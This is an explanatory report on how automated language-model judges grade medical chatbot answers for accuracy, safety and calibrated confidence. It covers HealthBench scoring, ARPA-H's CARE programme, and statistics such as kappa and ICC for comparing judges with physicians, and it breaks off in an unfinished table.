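# Automated judges for factuality, safety and uncertainty in clinical language model evaluation

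## What is an automated clinical judge, and why is one needed?

An automated clinical judge is a program that grades medical text written by a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The text may be a reply to a patient's question, a draft note of a consultation or a summary of a hospital record. The model that wrote it is called the answering model. The judge is usually also a language model. It receives the text and grading instructions, often with the question or record the text is based on, and returns a score, a yes-or-no verdict or a list of problems. Judges are already in routine use. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes one as the standard check on AI scribes, the tools that draft a clinical note from a recorded consultation.

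Developers and hospitals use automated judges because language models produce medical text much faster than physicians can read it. A judge is useful only if its verdicts generally agree with those of a competent physician, who checks a medical answer for several different things at once.

### Three properties of a medical answer

*AI Gives Medical Advice Every Day. Who's Checking Whether It's Safe?* (Ballon, University of Southern California (USC), August 2026) opens with a mother asking a chatbot whether acetaminophen (paracetamol) is safe for her baby. The chatbot says yes. The reply is true, but it may lead to an overdose, because infants' and children's versions can differ in concentration and so require different doses.

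According to the FDA, the US drug regulator, companies used to sell liquid acetaminophen for infants at 80 mg per 0.8 mL or 80 mg per mL, and for children at 160 mg per 5 mL. The strongest infant drops therefore contained 100 mg per mL and the children's liquid 32 mg per mL, so a parent who followed the children's directions with those drops would give about three times the intended dose. In April 2011 the FDA reported that this kind of confusion was making infants seriously ill and that some had died of liver failure. Companies now make only the weaker liquid, though old drops may remain in medicine cabinets, according to the consumer guide *Acetaminophen Safety with Children*. The exact mix-up in Ballon's example should now be rare among American families. But answering only "yes" still leaves out how much to give, and too much acetaminophen can damage the liver.

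A text is factually accurate if its statements are true or, in a note or summary, if the underlying record supports them. The chatbot's "yes" is accurate by this definition. A false or unsupported statement is a commission error, which most of the literature calls a hallucination when a language model makes it.

Safety concerns whether someone who acts on the text could come to harm. Both commission errors and omissions can cause harm, an omission being something clinically necessary that the text leaves out. Hussain, Malin and colleagues (2026), in *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions*, describe a user who mentions thoughts of self-harm to a chatbot, which suggests talking to a trusted friend or relative. Nothing in the reply is false, but it gives no crisis line and no advice to seek emergency or professional help. Some false statements, on the other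 hand, do little damage. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, examined errors in chatbot answers about pregnancy. They judged that a false claim about the use of stirrups during amniocentesis (a test of the fluid around the fetus) was unlikely to hurt anyone, but that one about how much bleeding is normal afterwards could.

An answer has well-founded confidence if it is as definite as the available information justifies. Over many answers, a model's confidence is calibrated if the certainty it expresses, in numbers or in words, matches how often it is right. In a single answer, the typical failure is over-commitment, where the model gives a definite clinical answer without enough information to support one. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) tests for this by deleting the second half of the user's last message and checking whether the model acknowledges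 the gap, hedges or asks a question. The mother in Ballon's example has not mentioned the baby's age or weight, or which product she has at home, so a chatbot that says yes without asking may well be right, but partly by luck.

### What exams and word-overlap scores leave out

The easiest way to measure a language model's medical ability is to give it exam questions. A multiple-choice question describes a case and offers a few possible answers, and the score records whether the model picked the right one. The model writes no advice that could be checked for false statements or missing warnings. The case normally contains everything needed to answer the question, so the exam doesn't test whether the model can recognize that information such as a patient's weight or age is missing. A lucky guess earns the same mark as a well-grounded answer.

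DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* that models' strong performance on medical licensing exams does not translate directly into answering patients' questions. Marc Succi of Harvard Medical School, who with colleagues tested 21 models on 29 clinical cases, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that many benchmarks assess only final answers or exam-style questions, whereas real care "involves uncertainty, evolving information and stepwise decision-making".

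Word-overlap scores can at least be applied to free text. The best known, BLEU and ROUGE, count how many words and short phrases a generated text shares with an approved reference text. But medical meaning often depends on a single word. If the reference is "This medicine is not safe with warfarin", the wrong answer "This medicine is safe with warfarin" shares all its words with the reference, while a correct paraphrase such as "avoid combining the two drugs" shares almost none. Hussain and colleagues conclude that these scores fail to identify either hallucinations or omissions in therapeutic conversations. The scores also need a reference answer for every question, and DeLucia and colleagues observe that real deployments rarely have one. Neither kind of score shows whether the answering model should have been less sure.

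### The limits of physician review

The remaining option is to read the answers. Expert review is the most reliable method available, but it is slow. *Large language models versus expert clinicians in optimizing Chinese patient education materials*, a study of leaflets about jaw-joint disorders, reports that generating a text took under 10 seconds, while a clinician took 5.1 minutes on average to review the draft, about thirty times as long. The study covered only 15 topics in one narrow field, and review times will differ for other kinds of text, but the gap is so wide that the exact figure hardly matters. At 5.1 minutes each, a million answers would take 85,000 hours to review, or a week's work for more than 2,000 full-time reviewers. One estimate from 2023–24 put the number of medical questions sent to OpenAI's systems in the millions each week.

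Careful review takes even more work, because serious errors are uncommon and one reader is not enough. Hussain and colleagues required three people from different groups (clinicians, administrators, patients and carers) to agree on each label in their collection of mental health answers, with a senior expert to settle disputes. The 4,418 answers included 87 hallucinations, which works out to roughly 150 readings per hallucination.

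Human reviewers are also inconsistent, and researchers have no standard way of organising them. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies in which people graded medical answers from language models. Panels generally had five members or fewer, most often clinicians from a single specialty. Many studies used five-point scales or the researchers' own scoring guides, and definitions of terms such as "accuracy" varied between studies. The results are therefore hard to compare, even when the individual studies are sound.

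Professional qualifications do not guarantee agreement either. Hussain and colleagues asked 233 people to find the errors in their answers, then excluded those who scored very poorly, which left 55. They scored people with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of errors a person catches with the share of that person's flags that are right. Licensed mental health providers averaged 0.43 and members of the general public 0.67. The comparison covers only nine providers and 15 members of the public after heavy filtering, so it is weak evidence that laypeople are better at the task, but better evidence that a single clinician's reading is an unreliable reference standard. A reference standard is the set of expert labels against which researchers test a judge.

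### The CARE programme

In April 2024 the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a US government agency that funds high-risk medical research, opened a programme aimed at automating this work, called Chatbot Accuracy and Reliability Evaluation (CARE). According to ARPA-H's launch statement, the goal was to evaluate patient-facing chatbots with "the efficiency of computational methods and the accuracy of human experts". The agency limited each project to 24 months and $8 million.

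ARPA-H's call for proposals, *Chatbot Accuracy and Reliability Evaluation (CARE)* (2024), sets numerical targets for that aim. By the final stage, a team's tool should find 90% of the hallucinations that a human expert finds, and 90% of the answers that an expert finds incomplete. It should need a fifth of the expert time and run ten times faster than at the start. On a new medical topic, it should keep 95% of its original detection rate. For confidence, teams are to draw two calibration curves, one from human assessments and one from the tool's. A calibration curve shows how often answers are right at each level of expressed certainty. The mean squared difference between the two curves should fall below 0.1.

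Some of these targets are less demanding than they look. If the curves run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, a mean squared difference of 0.1 allows a typical gap of about 32 percentage points between the tool's estimate and the human one. The list also sets no limit on false alarms, so a tool that flagged every answer would meet both 90% detection targets. Only the requirement to save expert time discourages false alarms, because experts have to spend time checking them.

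To argue for urgency, ARPA-H wrote in the same document that between a third and a half of a leading chatbot's answers contained at least one serious hallucination. It cited SelfCheckGPT, a 2023 paper that studied machine-written biographical articles rather than medical answers, so the figure does not show how often medical chatbots go wrong.

ARPA-H's *Project Awardees* lists awards under this heading to USC, Vanderbilt University Medical Center and Raytheon BBN Technologies. ARPA-H also funds a Stanford project on chatbots that explain scan results and discharge instructions. The four awards total up to $24.7 million. The USC and Vanderbilt projects have produced the most work on the topics discussed here.

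USC's project, ALICE (Assessing LLM Integrity for Clinical Engagement), had a $6.2 million award that ran until 17 September 2026. ARPA-H's *ALICE* award page lists hallucinations, omissions and "miscalibrated linguistic certainty" as targets, with childhood infections and cystic fibrosis as the first topics. The team has since reported that first-time readers of an answer caught only about a fifth of the factual errors that later review confirmed. It also reported that its best method for detecting omissions found more than 90% of them in one set of tests, but with many false alarms. Ballon's account of the project, published three weeks before the award ended, includes no result on certainty.

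The Vanderbilt Chatbot Accuracy and Reliability Evaluation System (V-CARES) won funding of up to $7.3 million over two years. It targets hallucinations, omissions and "misaligned values", meaning answers at odds with what patients and clinicians want from a chatbot (Govern, 2024, *New evaluation system to render AI chatbots safe, empathetic*). The test cases are major depression and generalised anxiety disorder. The project plans to involve about 400 patients and to give chatbots ratings that hospitals could use when choosing a product (Vanderbilt University Medical Center, 2025, *rating the chatbots for reliability in health care*). Susannah Rose, who leads the project, hopes that a C+ for medical content would shame a company into improving.

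Two papers from V-CARES investigators appeared in April 2026. In one, *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions*, Ni, Qadir and colleagues (2026) sent 2,075 artificial but realistic mental health questions to Llama 3.3, an open-weight model now well behind the leading ones. Three people labelled each answer, and they found hallucinations in 6.5% of answers and omissions in 13.2%. On questions about crisis and suicide, the hallucination rate was lower, at 4.3%, but the omission rate was 36.2%. A grader who checked only factual accuracy would have rated those answers better than average. Newer models will have different rates, but the result is a good reason to grade accuracy and safety separately.

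The other paper, by Hussain and colleagues, tested whether software could find such errors. The team asked language models to rate each answer for hallucinations on a scale from 1 to 10. With the most favourable cut-off, GPT-4o-mini caught 9% of the hallucinations in the team's own collection and GPT-5 caught 15%. The team got better results by having a language model score narrower features of each answer, such as contradictions, invented names and hedging, and training conventional statistical classifiers to weigh those scores. One such classifier caught 67% of hallucinations and, in a separate test, 63% of omissions.

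### Measuring a judge against physicians

Detection rates like these are hard to interpret without knowing the number of false alarms. Suppose physicians read 100 chatbot answers and call 10 unsafe. A judge given the same answers flags 8 of the 10 unsafe ones and 18 of the 90 safe ones. The table compares this judge with one that never flags anything.

| Statistic | Definition | Judge that flags 26 answers | Judge that never flags |
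|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of unsafe answers that the judge flags | 8 of 10 = 0.80 | 0 of 10 = 0 |
| Specificity | Share of safe answers that the judge leaves unflagged | 72 of 90 = 0.80 | 90 of 90 = 1 |
| Precision | Share of the judge's flags that are right | 8 of 26 = 31% | No flags to count |
| Raw agreement | Share of all answers on which judge and physicians agree | 80 of 100 = 80% | 90 of 100 = 90% |
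| Kappa | Agreement after removing what chance alone would produce | About 0.35 | 0 |

The judge that never flags an answer has higher raw agreement with physicians than the working judge, because most answers are safe. Kappa corrects for this by calculating (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement). Chance agreement is what two raters would reach if each flagged at their usual rate but picked the answers at random. Physicians flag 10% of answers and the working judge flags 26%, so by chance both would flag 0.10 × 0.26 of the answers and both would pass 0.90 × 0.74, for a total of 0.692. The working judge's kappa is then (0.80 − 0.692) ÷ (1 − 0.692), or about 0.35, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. For the judge that never flags, observed and chance agreement are both 0.90, so its kappa is 0.

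The same problem occurs in real evaluations. Hussain and colleagues tried SAC3, an existing hallucination detector, on their mental health answers, and it reached 90% accuracy but caught no hallucinations. Human reviewers can produce the same pattern. In Cecil and Freedman's study, pairs of first-time readers agreed on 85% of passages, but Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa that can handle more than two raters, was only about 0.15.

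Precision depends heavily on how rare bad answers are. If the working judge kept its sensitivity and specificity of 0.80 on the collection with 87 hallucinations in 4,418 answers, it would flag about 70 of the hallucinations and about 866 sound answers, so only 7% or 8% of its flags would be right. Hussain and colleagues report a precision of 77% and an overall accuracy of 75% for the classifier they trained, and they present these results as holding up although errors are rare in their data. But the two figures are compatible only if the test contained about as many bad answers as good ones, and the paper does describe balanced sampling. At the true rate of 2%, roughly 6% of the flags from a classifier with the same sensitivity and specificity would be right. It could still help to choose answers for a physician to read, but its flags would be wrong too often to treat as findings.

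Many judges give a score instead of a yes or no, and two other statistics are used for these. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how consistently raters score the same items on a numerical scale. It is near 1 when almost all the variation in scores comes from real differences between the items. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a judge ranks a randomly chosen bad answer as worse than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. When DeLucia and colleagues asked language models to distinguish complete answers to patients from incomplete ones, the AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.66.

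## How does a language model grade a clinical answer?

In most systems, the judge is an ordinary language model with a written prompt, though some teams, such as the MedVAL project, train a model for the job. The prompt determines what information the judge has, which question it answers and what form the verdict takes. These choices affect the result as much as the choice of model does.

### One grading call

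Inspect Evals' *HealthBench* documents a typical grading call. Inspect Evals is the UK AI Security Institute's library of model tests, and HealthBench is a medical test that OpenAI released in May 2025. In the example, a 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes writes that her doctor wants to start her on insulin, but she is scared of needles and worried about low blood sugar. The answering model explains why doctors prescribe insulin, lists the symptoms of low blood sugar, mentions that modern pens have very fine needles and tells her to follow her doctor's dosing instructions.

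The testing program then sends the judge the conversation, one criterion from the rubric, and instructions to reply in JSON, a text format that other programs can read. For the criterion "Addresses needle phobia concerns", the judge might reply that the answer meets it and explain in a sentence that the answer mentions fine needles and injection technique. The program records the verdict, looks up how many points the criterion is worth, and starts a new call for the next criterion. Grading a single conversation can take 10 to 20 calls.

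By default, the judge is GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and its only assigned role is "a helpful assistant". The program sets the judge's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero so that repeated calls give nearly the same verdict.

The judge can check the needle criterion from the answer alone. Another criterion in the same example, "Fabricates additional clinical information", carries a penalty of 8 points. The judge marks the answer as free of fabrication, but its input includes no textbook, guideline or patient record, so this verdict depends entirely on what the judge model learned about insulin in training. Both verdicts have the same format and count toward the same score.

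Even a judge that makes no mistakes can produce a misleading score if the answering model received the wrong input. *MDIA* (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026) describes a case from HealthBench Professional, a later version of the test. In 115 of its 525 tasks, the user sends a follow-up, such as a request for a table of permitted foods after a question about a diet. A standard testing program gave the answering model only the last message, so the model had to write the table without knowing which diet the user meant, while the grading criteria covered the whole conversation. Including every message raised the score by about six points.

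### Grading with and without a reference

A judge can't verify facts about a particular patient from general medical knowledge alone. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?*, Du, Yu and colleagues (2026) therefore give the judge the correct values. Their benchmark, PhysAssistBench, tests language models as assistants that answer physicians' questions from real, de-identified hospital records. The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, receives the answer, the relevant data from the record and a list of rubric items, and returns a pass or fail with a reason for each item. One item, for example, is that the answer states a potassium level of 5.2. The judge can check this against the record with almost no medical knowledge, but without the record it could only assess whether 5.2 is plausible.

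An expert's answer can also serve as a reference, but it is harder to use because two good answers may differ. A judge that treats the expert's text as a template will fail a sound treatment plan that the expert didn't choose. A judge that only checks whether the reference's facts are present will miss false additions, giving a cancer summary with an invented metastasis the same marks as one without it.

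*Challenges in AI Based Tumor Board Case Summarization and Recommendations* addressed this second problem. The researchers broke a reference summary into separate facts, and expert annotators checked which of these each generated summary contained. The annotators then graded whatever the summary had added, and rated the harm from each hallucination as minimal, medium or severe. An automated judge could follow the same procedure, but it would need the patient's notes, which the annotators had, to tell a true addition from a false one.

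### Ratings, comparisons and yes/no questions

The simplest verdict is a number, usually from 1 to 5, whose meaning depends on a written description of each point on the scale. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) provide such descriptions for seven aspects of an answer in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*. For factual accuracy, a 1 means that a false statement could directly harm the patient, for example through a wrong dose. A 3 means the answer has only minor errors of no clinical consequence. Jiang and colleagues have not yet tested whether raters using the scale agree, and they write that raters still need case-specific criteria to know which findings and omissions matter.

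Human raters can resolve an unclear scale by talking to each other. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, six Kenyan family physicians scored answers in 11 domains, each from 1 ("very poor") to 5 ("excellent"). One domain was the likelihood of harm, where it isn't obvious what "excellent" means. The physicians had an orientation session before scoring and discussed unclear ratings as a group. A language model judge has only its prompt to explain the scale, so any ambiguity in the scale affects its scores.

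In pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two answers to the same question instead of scoring each on a scale. This suits a developer who wants to know whether a new model improves on the old one. The order of the answers can affect the judge's choice, so careful evaluators run each comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time. The result is only relative, so one answer wins even if both recommend an overdose. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that a panel of physicians rated answers from GPT-5.5 Instant above answers by other physicians. The panel also recorded specific failures, such as missed warning signs, which a preference alone would not have shown.

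Yes/no questions break the judgement into smaller parts. *A scalable framework for evaluating health language models* (Metwally and McDuff, 2025) describes a Google study that replaced broad rating questions with a longer list of narrow yes/no questions. The answers being rated covered diabetes, heart disease and obesity, and drew on users' own data from wearable devices and blood tests. Raters agreed significantly more with each other on the yes/no questions than on the rating scales, as measured by the intraclass correlation.

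The full list took people too long, so the team filtered it. For each criterion, Google's Gemini model read the user's question and the answer, then predicted whether the criterion was relevant. Its predictions matched the majority view of three medical experts 77% of the time. Removing the irrelevant criteria cut evaluation time by more than half, and raters finished faster than they did with the rating scales. Gemini's filter improved agreement as much as the experts' own choice of criteria did.

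The filter might hide omissions. Gemini sees the answer when it decides which questions are relevant, so it could discard a question because the answer doesn't cover that subject.

Google's team also tested whether a judge using the yes/no rubric could detect a bad answer. For 141 people with conditions such as diabetes or high cholesterol, a language model answered health questions twice, once with the person's full data in the prompt and once with the key test results removed and an instruction not to use personal data. An automated judge using yes/no questions consistently scored the full-data answers much higher. With rating scales, the difference was smaller and inconsistent. This is good evidence that narrow questions make a judge more sensitive, but the flaw was large and always of the same kind, so the experiment doesn't show whether the judge would detect a wrong dose in an otherwise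 personal and detailed answer.

### HealthBench: criteria for every case

Google's team filtered one general list of questions, whereas each conversation in HealthBench has its own rubric. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI worked with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. The benchmark has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, or about ten per conversation. Some conversations are synthetic, and others come from people trying to make models fail.

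Inspect Evals reports that about 39% of the criteria concern completeness, 33% accuracy, 16% awareness of context, 8% communication and 4% following instructions. Safety has no separate category, so a dangerous answer loses marks only if a physician wrote a criterion that covers the danger.

Each criterion carries points, positive for something a good answer should contain and negative for something it should not. The score for a conversation is

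points earned ÷ maximum positive points

where "points earned" includes any penalties. Suppose a rubric for the question about acetaminophen and the baby has three criteria:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Says that the dose depends on the baby's weight | +10 |
| Advises checking the concentration on the label | +5 |
| Says that an extra dose does no harm | −8 |

The maximum is 15 points, because only positive points count towards it. An answer that meets the first and third criteria earns 10 − 8 = 2 points and scores 2/15, or 13%. Without the false reassurance, it would have scored 10/15, or 67%. An answer that meets only the third criterion scores −8/15, or −53%. HealthBench keeps such negative scores for single conversations and limits only the final average to the range from 0 to 1.

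An answer that meets all three criteria, including the one for the dangerous statement, scores 7/15, or 47%. An answer that meets only the criterion for advising the mother to check the label scores 5/15, or 33%. The answer with the dangerous statement scores higher because the points for its good advice outweigh the penalty for the harm. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese clinical cases, calls this scoring "compensatory" and instead uses a threshold rule that requires an answer to satisfy requirements jointly.

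The same verdicts can produce very different scores depending on how they are combined. PhysAssistBench groups its questions into sessions of four. Claude Opus 4.7 passed an average of 68% of the rubric items in English. Du and colleagues also used the same judge's verdicts to count the sessions in which all four answers passed at least 60% of their items. Claude did this in 23.5% of sessions, and in 8% when the threshold was 75%. The average is the least informative of the three figures for a hospital that wants to know how often a physician could get through a whole session without a poor answer.

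### What HealthBench Professional changed

In April 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, which covers questions from clinicians. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026) summarises how it was built. A physician held a conversation with a model, wrote the rubric and rated the model's answer from 1 to 7. A second physician reviewed the case, and a third stage settled anything unclear. OpenAI kept 525 of 15,079 candidates. Each rubric criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points.

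The tasks are deliberately hard. About a third come from physicians who tried to expose the models' weaknesses, and difficult conversations are about 3.5 times as common as in the original pool. Cruz and Rey-Blanco count 236 consultations on patient care, 147 research questions and 142 writing tasks.

The new scoring penalizes length, since a long answer has more chances to meet a criterion. Each answer loses 1.47 points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, so a 4,000-character answer loses about 6 points. The judge is now GPT-5.4, a stronger model than the one OpenAI used for the original benchmark. In its main comparisons, OpenAI averages eight samples per task, which reduces the effect of an unusually good or bad response.

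The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports the first results. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, and the same model inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's product for health professionals, scored 59.0. Physicians with unlimited time and internet access, but no AI, scored 43.7. OpenAI built the test, supplied the judge and made the top-scoring product, which could affect the scores in both directions. Physicians rated difficulty by how OpenAI's models performed, so the selection favours cases those models handle poorly, but a GPT-5.4 judge may be lenient towards answers from GPT-5.4.

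The score of 59 is the percentage of rubric points earned on cases chosen for difficulty, not the percentage of answers that were acceptable. Before the launch, physicians tried the same product, ChatGPT for Clinicians, in 6,924 conversations from their everyday work and, according to OpenAI, rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate. Those ratings were overall verdicts on routine cases, so quoting either figure alone is misleading.

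### Juries

Scores also depend on which model is the judge. Cruz and Rey-Blanco of TietAI built a diagnostic system on Google's Gemini models and had two judges grade it on HealthBench Professional. The final version scored 62.7 with GPT-5.4 as judge and 65.9 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The gap was much larger for an earlier version, which scored 52.2 and 61.0 respectively. When the team shortened the system's answers, the score from GPT-5.4 rose by about one point and the score from Gemini fell by about two. These changes are within the margin of error, but the earlier version's nine-point gap is not. HealthBench scores are therefore hard to interpret unless the judge is named, and comparisons between systems graded by different judges are of little use.

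Cruz and Rey-Blanco recommend using several independent judges. A jury is a group of judges whose verdicts are averaged or put to a vote. If one judge is too harsh on an answer and another too lenient, averaging partly cancels their errors, but it cannot remove an error that all the judges share.

Suppose each judge's score is off by a random amount with standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. The average of n judges then has an error with variance

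σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)

If each judge's typical error (σ) is 10 points and the judges' errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), averaging three judges reduces the typical error to 5.8 points. If ρ = 0.5, averaging three judges reduces it only to 8.2 points, and averaging a hundred only to 7.1. If every judge also scores 5 points too high, the average will be 5 points too high regardless of the number of judges.

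Language models are likely to make the same mistakes because they learn from much of the same text and, in a jury, usually receive the same prompt. Without the patient's record, three judges are no better than one at checking whether the potassium level was really 5.2.

Voting adds another complication when errors are hard to spot. Suppose three judges each catch 40% of bad answers, wrongly flag 10% of good ones, and make mistakes independently.

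| Rule | Bad answers caught | Good answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 40% | 10% |
| At least two of three judges flag the answer | 35% | 3% |
| At least one of three judges flags the answer | 78% | 27% |

With a majority vote, this jury catches fewer bad answers than a single judge because two judges rarely flag the same problem, but it also raises fewer false alarms. Flagging an answer whenever any judge objects catches more bad answers but raises more false alarms. The better rule depends on whether a missed error or an unnecessary review is worse. For patient safety, the majority vote that many teams use by default may well be the wrong choice.

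### How much of the judgement is already in the rubric?

Judges can look very accurate when they have a detailed rubric. Du and colleagues compared their judge with human annotators on 3,864 rubric items and found agreement on 95.4%. The answering model, GLM-5, passed about 70% of its items. Given that pass rate, a rough calculation puts kappa close to 0.9, which is excellent agreement.

The figure is less reassuring for safety. Only 334 of the items concerned hallucinations and safety, and the judge and annotators disagreed on 14 of them. If GLM-5 failed 14 of those items, a judge that passed every item would have agreed with the annotators just as often. All the answers also came from one model, and other models may make errors that are harder to recognise.

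The annotators were eight volunteers with research experience in clinical AI and language processing, not physicians. This hardly matters for many items, because the rubric already contains the medical decision. In one PhysAssistBench case, a man taking spironolactone, a drug that can raise potassium, has a potassium level of 5.2, just above the normal limit of 5.1. The physician asks whether the current dose is still safe. The rubric requires the answer to state the level, call it high, suggest pausing or reducing the drug, and recommend repeating the blood tests. Any careful reader can check these four things. The difficult part was deciding that the drug should be paused or reduced. Some physicians would continue it at 5.2 and repeat the test soon, and an answer recommending this would lose a quarter of its marks even if the judge applied the rubric perfectly.

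In PhysAssistBench, language models made most of those decisions. They planned the cases from patient records and wrote the reference answers, and another language model checked these for hallucinations and unsafe content. The eight annotators then confirmed that each rubric item matched its reference answer and revised 8% of the items. A physician assessed whether the sessions were realistic and made clinical sense, a much broader check than whether each required recommendation is correct. The 95.4% agreement shows that the judge can apply a list of requirements much as a person would, but it isn't evidence that the requirements are right.

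HealthBench has a stronger claim on this point because physicians wrote its criteria, although they often disagree about whether an answer meets them. Physicians who wrote answers without AI scored only 13% on the original benchmark, according to Inspect Evals. This is probably because the rubrics list everything an ideal reply might include and doctors write short replies, rather than because their advice is poor. The total score alone therefore doesn't distinguish a brief answer from a dangerous one.

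A physician also has to write each case's rubric before the judge can start, which is feasible for 525 or 5,000 test cases but not for the questions that patients send every day. OpenAI says that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week. It checks those answers with automated monitors that flag possible factual errors without a physician's rubric for each question, and it reports that the share of health responses with at least one flag fell by 71% in two months. The fall could mean that the answers have fewer errors, or that the remaining errors are ones the monitors are less able to recognise.

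## What does agreement with physicians prove?

Anyone who wants to rely on a judge must first compare its verdicts with those of physicians. Several teams report that their judge agrees with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other. How much this means depends on which cases each team chose, how it combined the physicians' opinions and what it counted as agreement.

### How to test a judge

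A sound test uses cases like those the judge will grade in practice, with enough bad answers to show whether it can detect them. Several physicians grade each case without seeing the judge's verdict or each other's. The developers finalize the judge's prompt before testing it on new cases, so that they can't keep adjusting the wording until the judge reproduces the physicians' grades. They also measure how well the physicians agree with each other, because a kappa of 0.6 between judge and physicians is poor if the physicians reach 0.9 among themselves, but respectable if they reach only 0.6.

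Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, followed most of these rules. Their judge grades AIVA, a Mayo Clinic assistant that answers patients' questions before and after surgery. They tested it on 1,285 exchanges with 112 real patients. Two physicians from a pool of three graded each exchange without seeing each other's grades, then settled disagreements by discussion, calling in the third if necessary. The team had refined the judge's prompt on 132 questions that physicians had invented, and left it unchanged for the patient exchanges. The judge received the clinic's approved guidance.

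Physicians and judge sorted each exchange into one of four categories, according to whether the question was within AIVA's scope and whether AIVA handled it properly. They chose the same category in 93.1% of exchanges, with a kappa of 0.852. The physicians considered 357 answers incorrect, and the judge flagged 322 of these, a sensitivity of 90.2%. It left 878 of the 928 correct answers unflagged, a specificity of 94.6%. (The paper swaps the two terms because it counts a correct answer as the positive result.)

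These are strong results, and real patients' questions make a much better test than exam questions. The team reviewed the judge's 50 main false alarms and found that in half of them the judge had failed a relevant answer for not being specific enough. But the team did no such review of the 35 incorrect answers that the judge passed, so the study doesn't show whether these answers were slightly vague or missed emergencies, which is what a hospital would most want to know.

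The judge and AIVA also run on the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they may miss the same errors. The 93.1% is the judge's agreement with the physicians' final consensus. The paper gives the two physicians' agreement before discussion in an appendix, but the main analysis doesn't compare the two figures. The study therefore can't show that the judge is as good as a physician, and Collaco and colleagues write that the study doesn't justify replacing a physician with the judge.

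### Comparing a judge with one physician

To show that a judge matches a physician, researchers must measure both against the same standard, usually the majority verdict of a panel. Each physician on the panel helps to form that majority and so tends to agree with it. To correct for this, researchers use leave-one-out comparison: they exclude one physician at a time, measure how well that physician agrees with the majority verdict of the others, and average the results across the panel.

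*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender et al., 2026) applied this method to MedQADE, a German benchmark. The October 2026 version of MedQADE has 3,800 fill-in-the-gap questions from flashcards that German medical students use, each with answers from five language models. Ten physicians graded the answers to a core set of 200 questions, and nine language model judges then graded the same answers. Both groups saw the answer printed on the flashcard.

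| Comparison on the core questions | Kappa | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One physician with another, averaged over all pairs | 0.612 | Not reported |
| One physician with the majority of the other nine | 0.709 | 0.668–0.746 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (best judge) with the majority of all ten | 0.694 | 0.619–0.754 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini with the majority of all ten | 0.616 | 0.544–0.682 |
| Gemma 3 4B (weakest judge) with the majority of all ten | 0.327 | 0.252–0.403 |

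Physicians agree better with a majority than with each other, because a majority vote removes many individual mistakes. The leave-one-out figure puts Gemini slightly below a physician. If the team had instead compared Gemini's 0.694 with the 0.612 for pairs of physicians, the judge would have looked clearly better than a physician.

With 200 questions, the difference could easily be chance, but as Philipp and colleagues point out, overlapping intervals do not establish equivalence. In their results, for example, GPT-5.4 Mini's interval also overlaps with the physicians', although its kappa is 0.09 lower.

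The answers were also very short, usually a single medical term, so the result is weak evidence of how well the judges would grade a page of advice. On the other hand, all nine judges were small or fast models set to reason as little as possible, and the strongest current models may well do better. The two best judges never declined to grade an answer, whereas physicians declined more often as questions got harder.

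In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025) studied much longer texts, which were summaries of patients' earlier visits that language models had written from real hospital notes. Seven physicians had scored 200 summaries on nine qualities, including accuracy and thoroughness. The team developed its judges on 160 of these and kept 40 for the test. The best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored each test summary seven times. The ICC between its median scores and the physicians' median scores was 0.818. An evaluation took the judge 22 seconds and a physician about 10 minutes. On a second task, judging lists of patients' diagnoses from another hospital's notes, the ICC was 0.710.

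An ICC of 0.818 shows that the judge's scores closely follow a panel's joint opinion. It doesn't show how the judge compares with one physician, because taking medians removes much of the noise from both the judge's and the physicians' scores. The judge's seven scores also come from a single model, so if that model applies the wrong standard for a thorough summary, repeated scoring won't correct the error.

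Croxford and colleagues tested substitution more directly by replacing one of the seven physicians with the judge. The panel's ICC did not change significantly. But this test would have trouble detecting even a bad judge. The reliability of the average score of n raters is approximately

n × r ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where r is the average correlation between two raters. If r is 0.48, the average of seven physicians has a reliability of 0.87. Replacing one of them with random numbers reduces r to about 0.34, because 6 of the 21 pairs no longer correlate at all, and the panel's reliability falls only to 0.79. A judge that was merely much worse than a physician would cause a smaller drop, perhaps too small to detect with 40 summaries.

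*MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) is a stronger warning about small samples. The study compared nine language models on 35 medical benchmarks and used a jury of three models to grade the free-text answers. The researchers tested the jury against clinicians' ratings of 56 answers. The jury's ICC with the clinicians was 0.47, while the clinicians' average ICC with each other was 0.43, and the researchers concluded that the jury was a valid substitute for clinicians.

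| ICC with clinicians | Jury | BERTScore | ROUGE-L | Clinicians with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
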